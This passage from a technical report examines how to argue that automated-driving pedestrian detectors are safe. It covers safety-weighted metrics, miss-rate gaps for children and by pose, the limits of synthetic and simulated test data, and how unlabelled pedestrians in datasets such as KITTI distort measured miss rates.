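The paper instead suggests defining a detection as safe if the predicted box contains the whole labelled box. IoU does not measure this. Suppose a pedestrian's label is 40 pixels wide. A predicted box of the same height that covers only 24 of those pixels has an IoU of 0.6, and so does a box 67 pixels wide that contains the whole person. The narrow box leaves out 40% of the person's width, perhaps the part nearest the car's path. Developers can correct many narrow boxes by enlarging every box after detection,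 without retraining the network. Enlargement does not help if the detector misses a pedestrian entirely, and it needs an upper limit because very large boxes make free road look occupied. For the labels, Gauerhof and colleagues allow boxes up to 10% larger than necessary.

Recall has a similar weakness because it doesn't account for how far away a missed pedestrian is. Suppose a car travels at 50 km/h in five separate tests, with a pedestrian standing in its path at 15, 30, 45, 60 or 75 metres. If detector A misses only the pedestrian at 75 metres and detector B misses only the one at 15 metres, both have a recall of 4/5.

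If each miss lasts half a second, the car travels another seven metres before it can respond. With detector A, the car can still stop in time by braking at 1.4 m/s². With detector B, it would have to brake at 12 m/s², well above the 8 m/s² typically possible on a dry road, so it hits the pedestrian. Weighting each person by the inverse of their distance shows this difference in the scores, which are then 0.91 for detector A and 0.56 for detector B.

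### Metrics weighted by danger

*Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) develops this idea into a safety-weighted recall and a reliability-weighted precision. Besides distance, the metric that Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues propose in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) includes an object's velocity, orientation and size and the damage a collision could cause. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) treats placing an object too far away as more dangerous than placing it too near, because a car that underestimates the distance tends to stop early.

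*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses physical quantities instead of a combined score. It calculates the hardest braking the car would need after missing an object, as in the example, and the speed the car would lose because of a persistent false positive. These are easier to use in a requirement because engineers can compare them with what the brakes and the road allow.

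A weighted score is still an average, so a detector with enough successes can score well despite a fatal miss. If a test contains 1,000 pedestrians at 15 metres, a detector can miss 50 of them and score 0.95. A safer requirement would limit how often a miss may leave the car too little room to brake.

Developers also have to choose which people the detector must detect. If they exclude everyone on the pavement, they miss the child who is about to run into the road. They can instead calculate every position a person could reach within a given time and include anyone who could get into the car's path. *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) describes such methods and builds safety into the loss function. This narrows the semantic gap where it arises, although developers still have to choose the assumed speeds and time limits.

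A safety-weighted metric needs evidence that better scores correlate with fewer collisions. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) compares its metric with collision rates in a simulation where the detector's output affects how the car drives. Metrics derived from crash scenarios have the same purpose. Without such a link, a score has limited meaning. *EPSM* (2025), which scores object and lane detection together, acknowledges that its metric cannot guarantee a vehicle's safety.

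### Errors spread evenly over groups and scenes

KI Absicherung's example criterion required errors to be spread evenly over all scenarios, because errors on a small group barely change the average. In one large set of labelled street images, children make up 2.9% of the pedestrians, so a detector that missed every child and no adult would still find 97.1% of all pedestrians.

A maximum miss rate for every group and type of scene is a better requirement than equal miss rates. Equal rates are not enough by themselves, since a detector that misses half the pedestrians in every group would meet that requirement. They may also be unattainable across scenes, because fog makes detection harder for any camera. Developers could equalise the rates by making the detector worse in clear weather.

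Fairness tests measure how unevenly a detector's errors fall across groups of people. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) reported clearly worse results for children. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight widely studied detectors, four for general objects and four for pedestrians, on 8,311 images from four datasets. Two people labelled gender and age by appearance, and a third settled disagreements. The skin-tone labels already existed for one dataset. The tests covered only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them, and counted a person as found if the IoU exceeded 0.5. The table gives the average miss rates from the paper's final version.

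| Groups compared | Miss rates | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Children and adults | 43.9% and 23.8% | 20.1 |
| Women and men | 21.5% and 20.3% | 1.2 |
| Women and men at night | 36.6% and 33.2% | 3.4 |
| Dark-skinned and light-skinned people | 29.7% and 30.2% | −0.4 |

All eight detectors missed a significantly higher proportion of children than of adults, and the difference was significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. Even detectors with a low overall miss rate showed this gap. Faster R-CNN, one of the two best detectors, missed 5.2% of adults but 26.1% of children.

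Li and colleagues suggest that children are harder to detect because they occupy fewer pixels. They show that children and missed pedestrians both tend to have small bounding boxes, but they do not compare children with adults of the same size in the image. Even if size explains the whole difference, the misses are still not acceptable. On the camera in the earlier calculation, an adult 1.7 metres tall reaches 50 pixels at 41 metres, but a child 1.1 metres tall does so only at 26 metres. At 50 km/h, a requirement for everyone above 50 pixels would therefore cover the child about a second later than the adult, so developers should set the limit as a distance in metres.

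The evidence on skin tone is much weaker. The first version of the paper reported that detectors missed dark-skinned people 7.5 percentage points more often and that the gap grew at night. The trade publication IoT World Today repeated the night-time finding in *Self-Driving Cars May Be Biased Against Skin Color, Children*. In the final version there is no average gap, and the three detectors with a significant difference missed light-skinned people more often. However, *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) cites a study in which detectors, including Faster R-CNN, recognised light-skinned people more reliably. The paper's final figures come from one dataset with 789 dark-skinned people, so a developer would need to run a separate test before claiming equal performance in an assurance case.

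Later work shows that the relevant groups can be defined by pose as well as by demographics. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities, using body-joint annotations to determine each person's pose. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the average miss rate was 22.5%. It was 6.8 percentage points higher for people whose legs were straight and close together than for those with bent or spread legs. It was also higher for people seen from the side than for those seen from the front (by 3.0 points) or back (by 6.3 points).

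Side views often show people crossing the road, and people with their legs together are often waiting to cross. The differences also persisted among people taller than 110 pixels, so small size does not explain them. Like Li and colleagues, Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested research detectors on single images. Their miss rates do not apply to cars with trackers and other sensors, but developers can use the patterns to choose specific groups to test.

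### How far completeness can be argued

Developers usually rely on three methods to argue that their requirements are complete. They check that the requirements cover every category in a taxonomy of the ODD, which classifies roads, weather and road users. They trace every hazard from the hazard analysis to at least one requirement, and they ask experts to look for omissions. Gauerhof and colleagues use the ODD to define the range of weather and people, and propose a failure analysis to identify faults such as a scratched lens. They ask for data with a "sufficient range" of each factor but don't specify how much is sufficient.

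As with KI Absicherung's loss scenarios, these methods cannot show that the list of categories or hazards is complete. A taxonomy from 2015 might have had no category for people on electric scooters, and every check against it would still have passed. Narrowing the ODD shortens the list but adds assumptions. For example, Gauerhof and colleagues' ODD leaves out people who step into the road away from the crossing, although a real car has to deal with them.

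Comparing two independent reviews can give a rough estimate of how many hazards both missed. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards and another finds 30, with 24 on both lists. The second team has found 60% of the first team's hazards. If its 30 hazards are also 60% of the total, there are about 50 hazards. The two lists contain 46 different hazards, so about four remain undiscovered. This estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. Experts with similar training tend to overlook the same things, so the true number of undiscovered hazards is probably higher.

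Loba and colleagues call real traffic an open context, meaning that nobody can fully specify it at design time because it is too complex, too unpredictable or still changing. Developers can therefore support the completeness claim only under assumptions. According to the University of York, they need to monitor performance in the field to find undiscovered weaknesses and check their assumptions about the environment. In the crossing example, they could record how often people step into the road away from crossings, and revise the requirements if this happens more often than the assurance case assumes.

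## Synthetic and simulated data as evidence for real roads

Real images of the most dangerous scenes are scarce, because nobody can ask a child to run in front of a car. Developers therefore generate such scenes on a computer, which also supplies exact labels. An assurance case that uses them relies on the claim that results on generated images, or in a simulator, show how the detector will behave on the road. How much support this claim needs depends on how the developers use the data:

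- If they train the network on generated images, a test on real images shows whether the training worked. The images do not have to be realistic, provided the real test is good enough.
- If they fill gaps in a test set, for example with children at dusk, they have to argue that a detector that finds the generated child would also find a real one.
- If they estimate a failure rate, the mix of scenes has to be right as well. Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 10% at night. A test set split evenly between day and night gives a miss rate of 5.5%. If only a tenth of real pedestrians appear at night, the true rate is 1.9%.

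Hawkins's stop-sign developers used synthetic images to fill gaps, whereas SMIRK only has to work in its simulator.

### KI Absicherung's synthetic pedestrians

*SynPeDS* (2022), by Thomas Stauner of BMW and colleagues, presents a synthetic dataset that KI Absicherung's partners built for safety analysis. Stauner and colleagues do not claim that the dataset is complete or free of bias. Korbinian Hagn of Intel, a co-author, reprints the paper in his dissertation, *Training and Validation of Visual Perception Functions for Autonomous Driving* (2024), where he also examines what such data can prove.

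The dataset has more than 200,000 frames of urban traffic. Designers built three-dimensional models of junctions, vehicles and people. They recorded human movements with motion-capture suits and applied many of these movements to the figures. Software then varied clothing, orientation, sky and sun from frame to frame, and a renderer calculated the image. Because nobody knew how realistic the images had to be, one group of partners used a game engine and another used a slower renderer that follows the paths of light more accurately.

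The labels cover even people who are completely hidden. Each frame has bounding boxes and a class for every pixel, and some frames also have the positions of people's joints. More than 50 further entries describe each pedestrian and the surroundings, including how much of the person is hidden, the contrast with the background, the height of the sun and whether the road is wet. Analysts can therefore relate a missed pedestrian to these conditions much more easily than with photographs.

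The variety is more limited than the number of frames suggests. The streets are based on five junction layouts, and there are 89 human figures, or 52 if the same figure in different clothes counts once. In an early batch, the figures stood only on the pavement. A network trained on that batch labelled the road under a pedestrian as pavement, and Hagn attributes this error to the figures' placement. The problem came from the choice of scenes, so perfect labels could not prevent it.

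### Noise, blur and colour fringes

Renderers usually simulate an ideal camera. Hagn and Grau (2022), in *Optimized Data Synthesis for DNN Training and Validation by Sensor Artifact Simulation*, tested whether the flaws of real cameras matter. They added blur, colour fringes and random noise to the project's images, let the brightest 2% of pixels turn white, and adjusted the brightness curve. They estimated the noise and the colour fringes from about ten photographs each, taken from Cityscapes, a dataset of German street scenes. An optimisation program then refined the settings.

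They trained a network on the synthetic images to assign one of 11 classes to every pixel and tested it on 500 real Cityscapes images. They scored it by mean IoU, which here compares areas of pixels instead of boxes and averages over the classes. The score rose from 40.4% without the camera flaws to 47.6% with them. Hagn and his co-authors report 81.3% for the same type of network trained on Cityscapes itself, so adding the camera flaws closed less than a fifth of the gap between training on synthetic images and training on real ones.

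Hagn and Grau optimised the settings on the same 500 images they used for the final score, which is a weakness of the experiment. This probably made little difference, because there were only five settings and most hardly changed from their starting values.

The content of the images also mattered. In the SynPeDS experiments, the IoU for people in Cityscapes rose from 40.8% after training on the first batches, which had 13 human figures, to 73.3% after training on the full dataset. Training on Cityscapes itself gave 78.5%. Later batches also added more images and better rendering, so the extra figures may not explain the whole increase. Training on VALERIE, Intel's own dataset from the project, which Grau and Hagn (2023) describe, came even closer to the result of training on real images.

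These results are good evidence that synthetic pedestrians can be useful for training. They do not establish Hagn's further conclusion that reducing the gap guarantees that any failure on the synthetic images comes from the network or its training data, rather than from the difference between synthetic and real images. Synthetic pedestrians can teach a network to recognise real ones even if a network trained on real pedestrians reacts differently to synthetic ones.

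### Measuring the gap

Training a network on one dataset and testing it on another measures the performance gap between them, but the result depends on which dataset is used for training. In the SynPeDS experiments, a network trained on scenes from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* reached an IoU of 76% for people in SynPeDS, while one trained on SynPeDS reached only 17% for people in the game.

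The result also depends on the choice of real test dataset. The network trained on SynPeDS scored 73% for people in Cityscapes but only 43% in A2D2, Audi's collection of street scenes. The network trained on Cityscapes did little better on A2D2, at 46%. Two sets of real photographs can therefore differ more than a synthetic set and a real one. A small gap between synthetic data and Cityscapes is weak evidence about another camera or city.

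Other measures compare the images without using the detector. For the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a network trained to classify photographs converts each image into a list of numbers, called features. The FID compares the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of these features for the two datasets:

FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Swapping the datasets does not change the FID, so it cannot reflect effects that depend on their order. Its results can also differ from those of a performance-based measure. When Hagn and Grau added camera flaws, the gap to all seven comparison datasets shrank on their performance-based measure, but the FID fell for only four.

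Paired scenes allow a more direct comparison. Lim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real*, rebuilt recorded drives from two South Korean districts in a digital twin, a simulator model of the actual streets and buildings. They replaced each vehicle with the most similar model in their library. They also made the rendered images more realistic with a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise step by step. Three detectors trained on real images then processed all three versions:

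| Test images | FID to real images | mAP of FCOS3D | mAP of DETR3D | mAP of PETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | – | 52.2 | 53.4 | 60.4 |
| Rendered | 101.3 | 24.8 | 30.8 | 31.1 |
| Rendered, then made realistic | 12.7 | 32.0 | 37.0 | 35.5 |

The diffusion model reduced the FID by 87%, but the detectors recovered only 15% to 27% of the mAP they had lost. Part of the remaining loss is due to geometry, since the corners of the simulated vehicles were misplaced by 57 cm on average. The experiment cannot separate the effect of geometry from that of differences in appearance.

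Lim and colleagues found the same images much more useful for training than for testing. A detector trained only on the realistic versions reached 90% of the mAP achieved with real training images, whereas FCOS3D kept only 61% of its mAP when tested on them. Success in training therefore does not prove that a synthetic test is valid. The study covered cars, buses and trucks but no pedestrians.

Comparing individual objects can show what is wrong with a simulator. In *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026), a study of roadside lidar, the simulated cars were 15% shorter than real ones and had half as many lidar points. When the researchers tested a detector on real data, two thirds of its confident pedestrian boxes were on street clutter that the simulation did not contain. SMIRK's developers had a similar problem with objects other than pedestrians. The lidar researchers also found that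 copying the density of real points, without modelling any objects, made simulated data look as similar to real data as real data does to itself. A good overall similarity score may therefore be weak evidence that the simulated pedestrians are realistic.

### Equal scores, different pedestrians

Even when a detector scores the same in simulation and on the road, it may miss different people. Suppose a team films 1,000 pedestrians, recreates each of them in a simulator and runs the detector on both versions:

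| | Found in simulation | Missed in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Found on the road | 960 | 20 |
| Missed on the road | 20 | 0 |

The simulation reproduced none of the 20 real misses, even though recall is 98% in both the real and simulated tests and the two results agree for 96% of the pedestrians. If the developers correct the 20 simulated misses, the detector may be no safer on the road. For an assurance case, the share of real misses that also occur in simulation is therefore more informative than recall or overall agreement.

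Hagn and Grau's performance-based measure, the earth mover's distance, detects some differences between two networks that their mean scores hide. It sorts each network's per-image scores and averages the absolute differences between the sorted lists. A network that scores 30 and 90 on two images has the same mean as one that scores 60 on both, but the distance between them is 30. However, sorting discards which image each score came from. If one network scores 30 and 90 and another scores 90 and 30 on the same two images, the distance is zero, although they fail on different images.

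Agreement rates between simulated and real tests need to be compared with the agreement expected by chance. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) compares rendered scenes of a car's interior with 53 recreations in a real car. The tested system was right in both versions or wrong in both for 89% of the features checked. A system that is right 90% of the time in each version would reach 82% agreement even if its errors in the two were unrelated. When errors are rare, a high agreement rate is therefore weak evidence that simulated results predict real ones.

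Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024), in *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration*, ran three detectors on 90 real street images and several synthetic versions of each. They counted a disagreement whenever a detector found an object in a real image but missed it in the synthetic version, or the reverse, and ignored small objects as too distant to matter. They tried 125 combinations of contrast, brightness and sharpness to reduce the disagreements. For one detector, the best combination left 105 disagreements with one type of synthetic image and 230 with another.

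The best combination also differed from detector to detector. Fidelity therefore depends on both the simulator and the detector, so retraining the detector can invalidate earlier evidence. Cheng and colleagues explain why a realistic appearance is not enough. A detector is guaranteed to give nearly the same output for a synthetic image and a matching real one only if the two differ by less than the disturbance it can tolerate, and neural networks often tolerate very little.

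The definition of safety-aware fidelity is too weak for estimating failure rates. It requires only that a synthetic image lead to the same result for the safety-relevant objects as some real image of the same scene. If a detector finds a pedestrian in nine real images of a scene and misses them in a tenth, a synthetic image of that scene meets the definition whether or not the detector finds the pedestrian in it.

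### Arguing that a simulator is credible

Regulators accept simulation as evidence if the manufacturer shows that the tools are credible. The EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, include a credibility assessment, and UNECE guidelines contain a similar one. Assessors consider what the simulator can do, how accurately it reproduces measured data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what expertise its users need, and whether it suits the operational design domain (ODD) and the intended test. The manufacturer must also compare simulated results with physical tests and describe the remaining uncertainty.

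The framework covers the whole chain of simulation tools and does not prescribe one figure for how closely simulated and real results must match. For a pedestrian detector, a validity argument would need at least the following:

- a statement of which scenes, camera and detector version the simulated results apply to
- paired real and simulated tests throughout that range, with enough real misses to compare
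- a limit, set before the test, on the share of real misses that the simulation fails to reproduce
- a reason to believe that the match also holds in scenes that nobody can film
- a new comparison whenever the detector, camera or renderer changes

The fourth point is the hardest because paired tests require real data, and developers need simulation most where they have none. Tests with dummies on a closed track can help with some dangerous scenes, but a dummy is also an imitation, so developers would have to show that the detector responds to it as it would to a person.

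*Synthetic Data*, from the European research project AIthena, similarly recommends that because synthetic data is less realistic than real data, it should be used with caution and alongside real data, and calls for expertise in validating the models.

### Generative world models

Some driving companies now generate test scenes with world models, networks trained on recordings to predict what a vehicle's sensors would register next. In March 2025, the British company Wayve presented GAIA-2, which generates video for several cameras at once. Waymo followed in February 2026 with a model, based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, that generates both camera and lidar data.

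World models let developers change a recorded drive without building every object by hand. They can add snow or make a pedestrian step into the road, then see how the car responds. Lim and colleagues tried something similar on a small scale by editing a recorded scene so that another car overtook and stopped. Because world models learn from real recordings, their light and textures can look more natural than a game engine's.

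World models introduce a new difficulty because one learned model is used to test another. If wheelchair users are rare in the world model's training recordings, it may draw them badly or make them look more like typical pedestrians. A detector trained on similar recordings may also be poor at detecting wheelchair users, but could still pass the test because the generated ones lack the features that cause it to fail. A renderer can also leave out important features, but engineers can inspect the object models it uses.

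Labels are also less certain, because a generative model may not follow its instructions exactly, whereas a renderer draws a pedestrian at known coordinates. Cheng and colleagues found it hard to control the number and position of vehicles in scenes from the image generator DALL-E 3, and had to label the results by hand. Hagn describes a similar problem with older generative models that make synthetic images resemble Cityscapes. These models sometimes add the Mercedes star from the bonnet of the car that recorded the real images, although the labels contain no such object.

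Developers could use a second detector to check the labels of generated scenes. But if they discard every scene in which that detector cannot find the pedestrian, they may remove the hardest cases from the test. So they need people to check a random sample that includes discarded scenes. They should also test the world model on recordings that were not used to train it, and compare which pedestrians the detector under test misses in the real and generated versions.

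### Weaknesses, comparisons and failure rates

Synthetic data has been most convincing as a way to find weaknesses. Hagn trained a classifier to predict, from properties such as size, contrast and occlusion, whether a detector should be able to find a rendered pedestrian. He then looked for pedestrians that the classifier labelled detectable but that detectors trained on real European street images missed. These included a man in traditional Arabian clothing and people sitting or kneeling, some of them children. Developers can check such a finding with a modest number of real photographs. If the weakness exists only in rendered images, they have lost some time but have not made a false safety claim.

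Synthetic data is also well suited to controlled comparisons, because developers can change one property of a scene and leave everything else the same. For SynPeDS, the partners created 16,000 test frames based on pedestrian scenarios from Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme. They varied 13 properties, including the pedestrian's pose and the type of parked car, and covered every combination of values for any three properties. The tests confirmed that detection depends on the pedestrian's contrast with the background and on which part of the body is visible. The partners used such findings to improve their detector.

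Rendering flaws matter less in these comparisons if they affect both versions of a scene equally. The result still applies only to the detector tested. In one of Hagn's experiments, slight noise improved the results of a network trained on Cityscapes but worsened those of a network trained on A2D2.

Simulation may not reduce the amount of real data needed to establish an absolute failure rate. Suppose a detector finds every pedestrian in a million simulated scenes that match the traffic in its ODD. Its miss rate on the road is then the share of these pedestrians it would miss if they were real. To show that this share is below 1 in 1,000, the detector must still find about 3,000 real pedestrians without a miss, as many as in a direct test, and each of them must also have a simulated counterpart.

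Simulation reduces the need for real data only if the developers can apply the result of one paired comparison to new scenes or later versions of the detector. Cheng and colleagues explicitly assume that the result carries over to new scenes and leave testing this to future work. Without evidence that it does, a sub-claim about the miss rate on real roads remains open, however many simulated pedestrians the detector finds. KI Absicherung's successor project, which according to Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Engineering* runs until February 2028, again uses both real and synthetic data for pedestrian detection.

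## Annotation errors and ambiguous ground truth

If no annotator labelled a pedestrian, the detector can miss that person without raising its measured miss rate. Simulators label their own images exactly, but camera images need human annotators, who increasingly use other neural networks to help. Goal G2, the claim that the detector misses at most 1 in 1,000 nearby pedestrians, therefore assumes correct labels as well as representative images.

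### How annotators make labels

A carmaker or supplier typically writes guidelines and sends the images to an annotation company. Annotators draw a tight box around each object, choose its class and record details such as how much of it is hidden. Reviewers then check some of the work.

For *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues interviewed 20 experts from companies and research institutes in this supply chain and identified 18 types of error. One expert objected to 140-page guidelines. Others reported that instructions reached annotators incomplete or altered, that reviewing everything by hand cost too much, and that annotators approved automatic labels without properly checking them. The interviews show how errors arise but do not measure how common they are.

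In pedestrian data, the main errors are:

- **Missed people.** Most are small, distant or partly hidden.
- **Loose boxes.** In lidar data, *Improving 3D Labeling in Self-Driving by Inferring Vehicle Information* (2026) found a car whose box was 0.4 metres too wide because it included the mirrors. A pedestrian's bag can have the same effect.
- **Wrong classes.** An annotator may label a cyclist as a pedestrian.
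- **Labels without a visible person.** Someone has disappeared behind a bus but keeps their box, or the "person" is a poster or a reflection in a shop window.
- **Inconsistent treatment of occlusion.** If a parked car hides the lower 60% of a pedestrian, one annotator may box the visible part and another the whole body. The IoU of the two boxes is only 0.4. At a threshold of 0.5, a detector that follows one rule fails a test that follows the other.

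### Error and ambiguity

Further checking can fix annotation errors but not ambiguous cases, because even careful annotators disagree about those. Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues (2024), in *Ambiguous Annotations*, trace ambiguity to two sources. Sometimes the image is too dark, blurred or obstructed to show whether a shape is a person. In other cases the class definitions are unclear. For example, many guidelines classify a cyclist waiting at a traffic light as a pedestrian if one foot is on the ground, but the foot may not be visible. More rules help only up to a point, because annotators cannot remember them all.

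Ambiguity from unclear class definitions and ambiguity from unclear images need different remedies in a safety test. The car must not hit pedestrians or cyclists, so testers can count both as people and avoid deciding which label applies. Merging the classes doesn't help when a blurred shape may or may not be a person, but later video frames may show which it was.

Schwirten and colleagues measure ambiguity by asking several annotators whether an object is a human being. If *y* of *n* annotators answer yes and *c* cannot tell, the ambiguity is

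α = 1 − (1 − c/n) × 2 × |y/(n − c) − ½|

α is 0 when the answers are all yes or all no, and 1 when they split evenly or nobody can tell. With six yes answers, three no answers and two "can't tell", α is 0.73.

The researchers used this measure on EuroCity Persons, a large set of European street images, but estimated the annotators' answers with a model instead of collecting them. They trained one detector on all the data and another without the people whose ambiguity was 0.65 or higher. The second detector had better precision but slightly lower recall, and did worse on people who were largely hidden. Removing ambiguous people from the test images improved every score for both detectors, although neither detector had changed.

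One recommendation is to remove highly ambiguous cases, especially in safety-critical applications, after developers have checked which kinds of people this affects. Removing them may save training time, but it is risky for a safety test. Ambiguity rises with occlusion, so the test would lose many of the people who are just emerging from behind a parked car.

### How many pedestrians the datasets leave out

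KITTI, a widely used set of German driving images, has 896 pedestrian labels in a validation set of 1,497 images. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), Penquitt, Klees and colleagues had annotators search these images again. Eleven people then judged whether each box contained a real human, and eleven judged what the person was doing. Difficult cases received more votes. Multiplying the share of "human" votes by the share of "standing or walking" votes gave the probability that the box contained a pedestrian.

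The number of pedestrians that the original annotators had overlooked depends heavily on who counts:

| Area and minimum height | Probability at least 0.5 | Probability at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image, any height | 683 | 272 |
| Whole image, 40 pixels | 157 | 83 |
| Outside "don't care" regions, any height | 341 | 121 |
| Outside "don't care" regions, 40 pixels | 91 | 42 |

KITTI's annotators deliberately left objects unlabelled in areas called "don't care" regions. If the 896 original labels are all correct, between 4% and 43% of pedestrians are unlabelled. The 4% figure is too low for tall pedestrians, because the original labels also include shorter ones. A label error rate therefore means little unless developers specify which people it covers.

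From a check of 200 images, the researchers estimated that about 0.5% of pedestrians were still missing from the new labels. At the average density, those images would contain roughly 210 pedestrians, so 0.5% is about one missing pedestrian. The upper 95% confidence limit on the missing rate would be about 2.3%.

A larger study by much of the same team, *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026), covered all classes in four datasets. Experts reviewed a sample of images and counted every visible object without a label:

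| Dataset | Missing from original labels | Missing after re-annotation |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 41.5% | 11.6% |
| Cityscapes | 11.1% | 3.8% |

The KITTI figures include "don't care" regions, so part of the gap is deliberate. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) corrected 97 KITTI images and added 430 boxes, 425 of them for cars, so the missing objects are not mainly pedestrians.

Even careful re-annotation can produce different pedestrian counts. The 2025 study counted 1,567 pedestrians in a KITTI validation set, and the 2026 study counted 1,469 in a set with the same number of images and original labels. The 2026 count is about 6% lower, although the 2025 count left out people less than 25 pixels tall.

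The new labels also changed the detectors' scores. RT-DETR, trained on KITTI's original labels, scored an average precision of 78.5% on those labels but 27.3% on the new ones. Grounding DINO, a general detector that finds objects from a text description, improved from 29.2% to 39.4%. The researchers suggest that the detectors trained on KITTI had adapted to its original labels. A detector can learn to ignore the same kinds of objects as its annotators, which affects the miss rate.

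### From label errors to the true miss rate

Suppose a test set shows 10,000 real pedestrians, of whom annotators left 200, or 2%, unlabelled. The detector misses 98 of the 9,800 labelled pedestrians, so its measured miss rate is 1%. The true rate depends on the other 200:

| Unlabelled pedestrians missed | All pedestrians missed | True miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 0.98% |
| Half | 198 | 1.98% |
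| All | 298 | 2.98% |

In general, the true miss rate is

(1 − u)m + uq

where *u* is the unlabelled share, *m* the measured miss rate and *q* the detector's miss rate on unlabelled people. Developers might hope that *q* is close to *m*, but annotators mostly overlook small and hidden people, who are also hard for a detector. The value of *q* is therefore likely to be much higher.

If developers know nothing about *q*, they have to assume that the detector misses every unlabelled person. Missing labels then add more to the upper limit than the measured misses do when *u* is larger than about *m*. In this example, a perfect score on the labelled pedestrians would still leave an upper limit of 2%. Reducing the unlabelled share to 1% while the measured miss rate stayed at 1% would lower the limit by practically the same amount, to 1.99%.

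No test score can support a claim once *uq*, the share of pedestrians who are both unlabelled and missed, reaches the claim's limit, which is 0.1% for G2. If 2% of pedestrians are unlabelled, even a detector with no measured misses would have to find at least 95% of those unlabelled pedestrians, and developers would have to prove it. Without evidence about *q*, the unlabelled share itself must be below 0.1%, however good the network is.

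Label errors can also make a detector look worse than it is. If 0.5% of the labels mark people who are completely hidden, those labels could account for half of a measured 1% miss rate. If 200 pedestrians are unlabelled, a detector that finds them all would record 200 false positives.

### Searching for label errors with a detector

*Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection* (Schubert, Kahl and colleagues, 2023) uses the training loss to find suspicious labels. Its two-stage detector first proposes areas that may contain an object, then classifies them and adjusts the boxes. For every proposal, the method adds up the classification and position losses from both stages, measured against the existing labels. The loss is high when the detector confidently finds an object where there is no label, or when it classifies a labeled area as background. People then review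 the proposals with the highest losses.

To test the method, the researchers corrupted 20% of the labels in BDD100k, a dataset of American driving images, by deleting, moving or reclassifying boxes and adding false ones. The method ranked a random label error above a random false alarm about 96% of the time, and 92% when the detector had also trained on corrupted labels.

Real errors were harder to find. Among the 200 highest-ranked proposals, reviewers confirmed 34 errors in BDD100k, mostly wrong classes, and 96 in KITTI. Of the KITTI errors, 75 were labels without a visible object and none were unlabeled objects, although the reviewers ignored "don't care" regions. The method can therefore find many errors without finding missing labels, which can hide a detector's failure to detect a pedestrian.

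Meta-classification adds a second model that estimates whether each of the detector's boxes is correct. If a box matches no label but the second model classifies it as correct, a person checks for a missing label. In the 2025 KITTI study, this improved results with one detector and worsened them with another. The method could find only errors that the detector's boxes covered, which were 186 of the 330 missing or badly placed pedestrian labels for one detector and 260 for the other. Without a minimum height, up to 66% of the errors went undetected.

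For all KITTI classes, Penquitt and colleagues found in 2026 that simply ranking unmatched boxes by the detector's confidence worked better than either method:

| Method | Label errors found | Proposals that were real errors |
|---|---|---|
| Detector confidence | 62% | 57% |
| Loss inspection | 25% | 21% |
| Meta-classification | 16% | 51% |

The comparison is not entirely fair to loss inspection, which had to use a different detector. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) trains a model directly on simulated errors and reports better results than earlier methods, including on real errors.

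A more basic limit of all these methods in an assurance case is that they depend on a model detecting something the annotators missed. If that model is the detector under test, or was trained on the same labels, the search will tend to overlook the same unlabelled people that the detector misses.

### Labels and audits from foundation models

Developers now also use foundation models, large models trained on broad data, to label images automatically. Griffin, Gangwar and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* that labelling BDD100k's training images this way costs 29 cents and takes about 20 minutes, while an annotation service would cost over $46,000. The researchers, most of whom work for the data-tool company Voxel51, found that automatic labels were a viable alternative for training in many cases.

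The model's labels are much weaker as ground truth. On the driving images, the best F1 score against human labels, which combines precision and recall, was 0.499. If precision and recall were equal, the model reproduced only about half the human labels. Some of its extra boxes may mark objects that people overlooked, but testers cannot assume that they do.

Foundation models can also audit existing labels. In *AutoVDC* (Vasa, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2025), researchers from Mercedes-Benz showed disputed boxes to vision-language models, which process images and text, and asked whether each label was correct. On deliberately corrupted KITTI labels, GPT-4.1 recognised 95% of the wrong classes but only 59% of the misplaced boxes. Training a smaller model for the task raised its success on misplaced boxes from 14% to 90%. These models are now more than a year old, so newer general models may need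 less special training.

On the original KITTI labels, the system flagged 71 annotations, of which 39 were real errors, mainly boxes around completely hidden objects. In the corrupted set, it removed 696 of 758 false annotations, but also 46 correct ones. Vasa and colleagues note that these 46 were often rare or difficult cases. If developers clean a safety test set this way without human review, they may delete the annotations of the pedestrians who are hardest to detect.

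*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes how companies combine automatic labelling, automated checks and retraining in a continuous loop. This loop can correct many errors quickly, but nothing triggers a correction if the labelling model, the checking model and the detector all miss the same person. Vasa and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that a model may learn a consistent label error as if it were correct.

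### Defeaters and replies

In the GSN diagram, developers should replace the unsupported assumption of correct labels with a goal, such as "at most 0.05% of pedestrians within 30 metres are unlabelled", and provide evidence for it. Each common reply removes only part of the doubt:

| Reply | Defeater it removes | Defeater that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Double annotation | Individual slips in boxes and classes | Both annotators make the same mistake |
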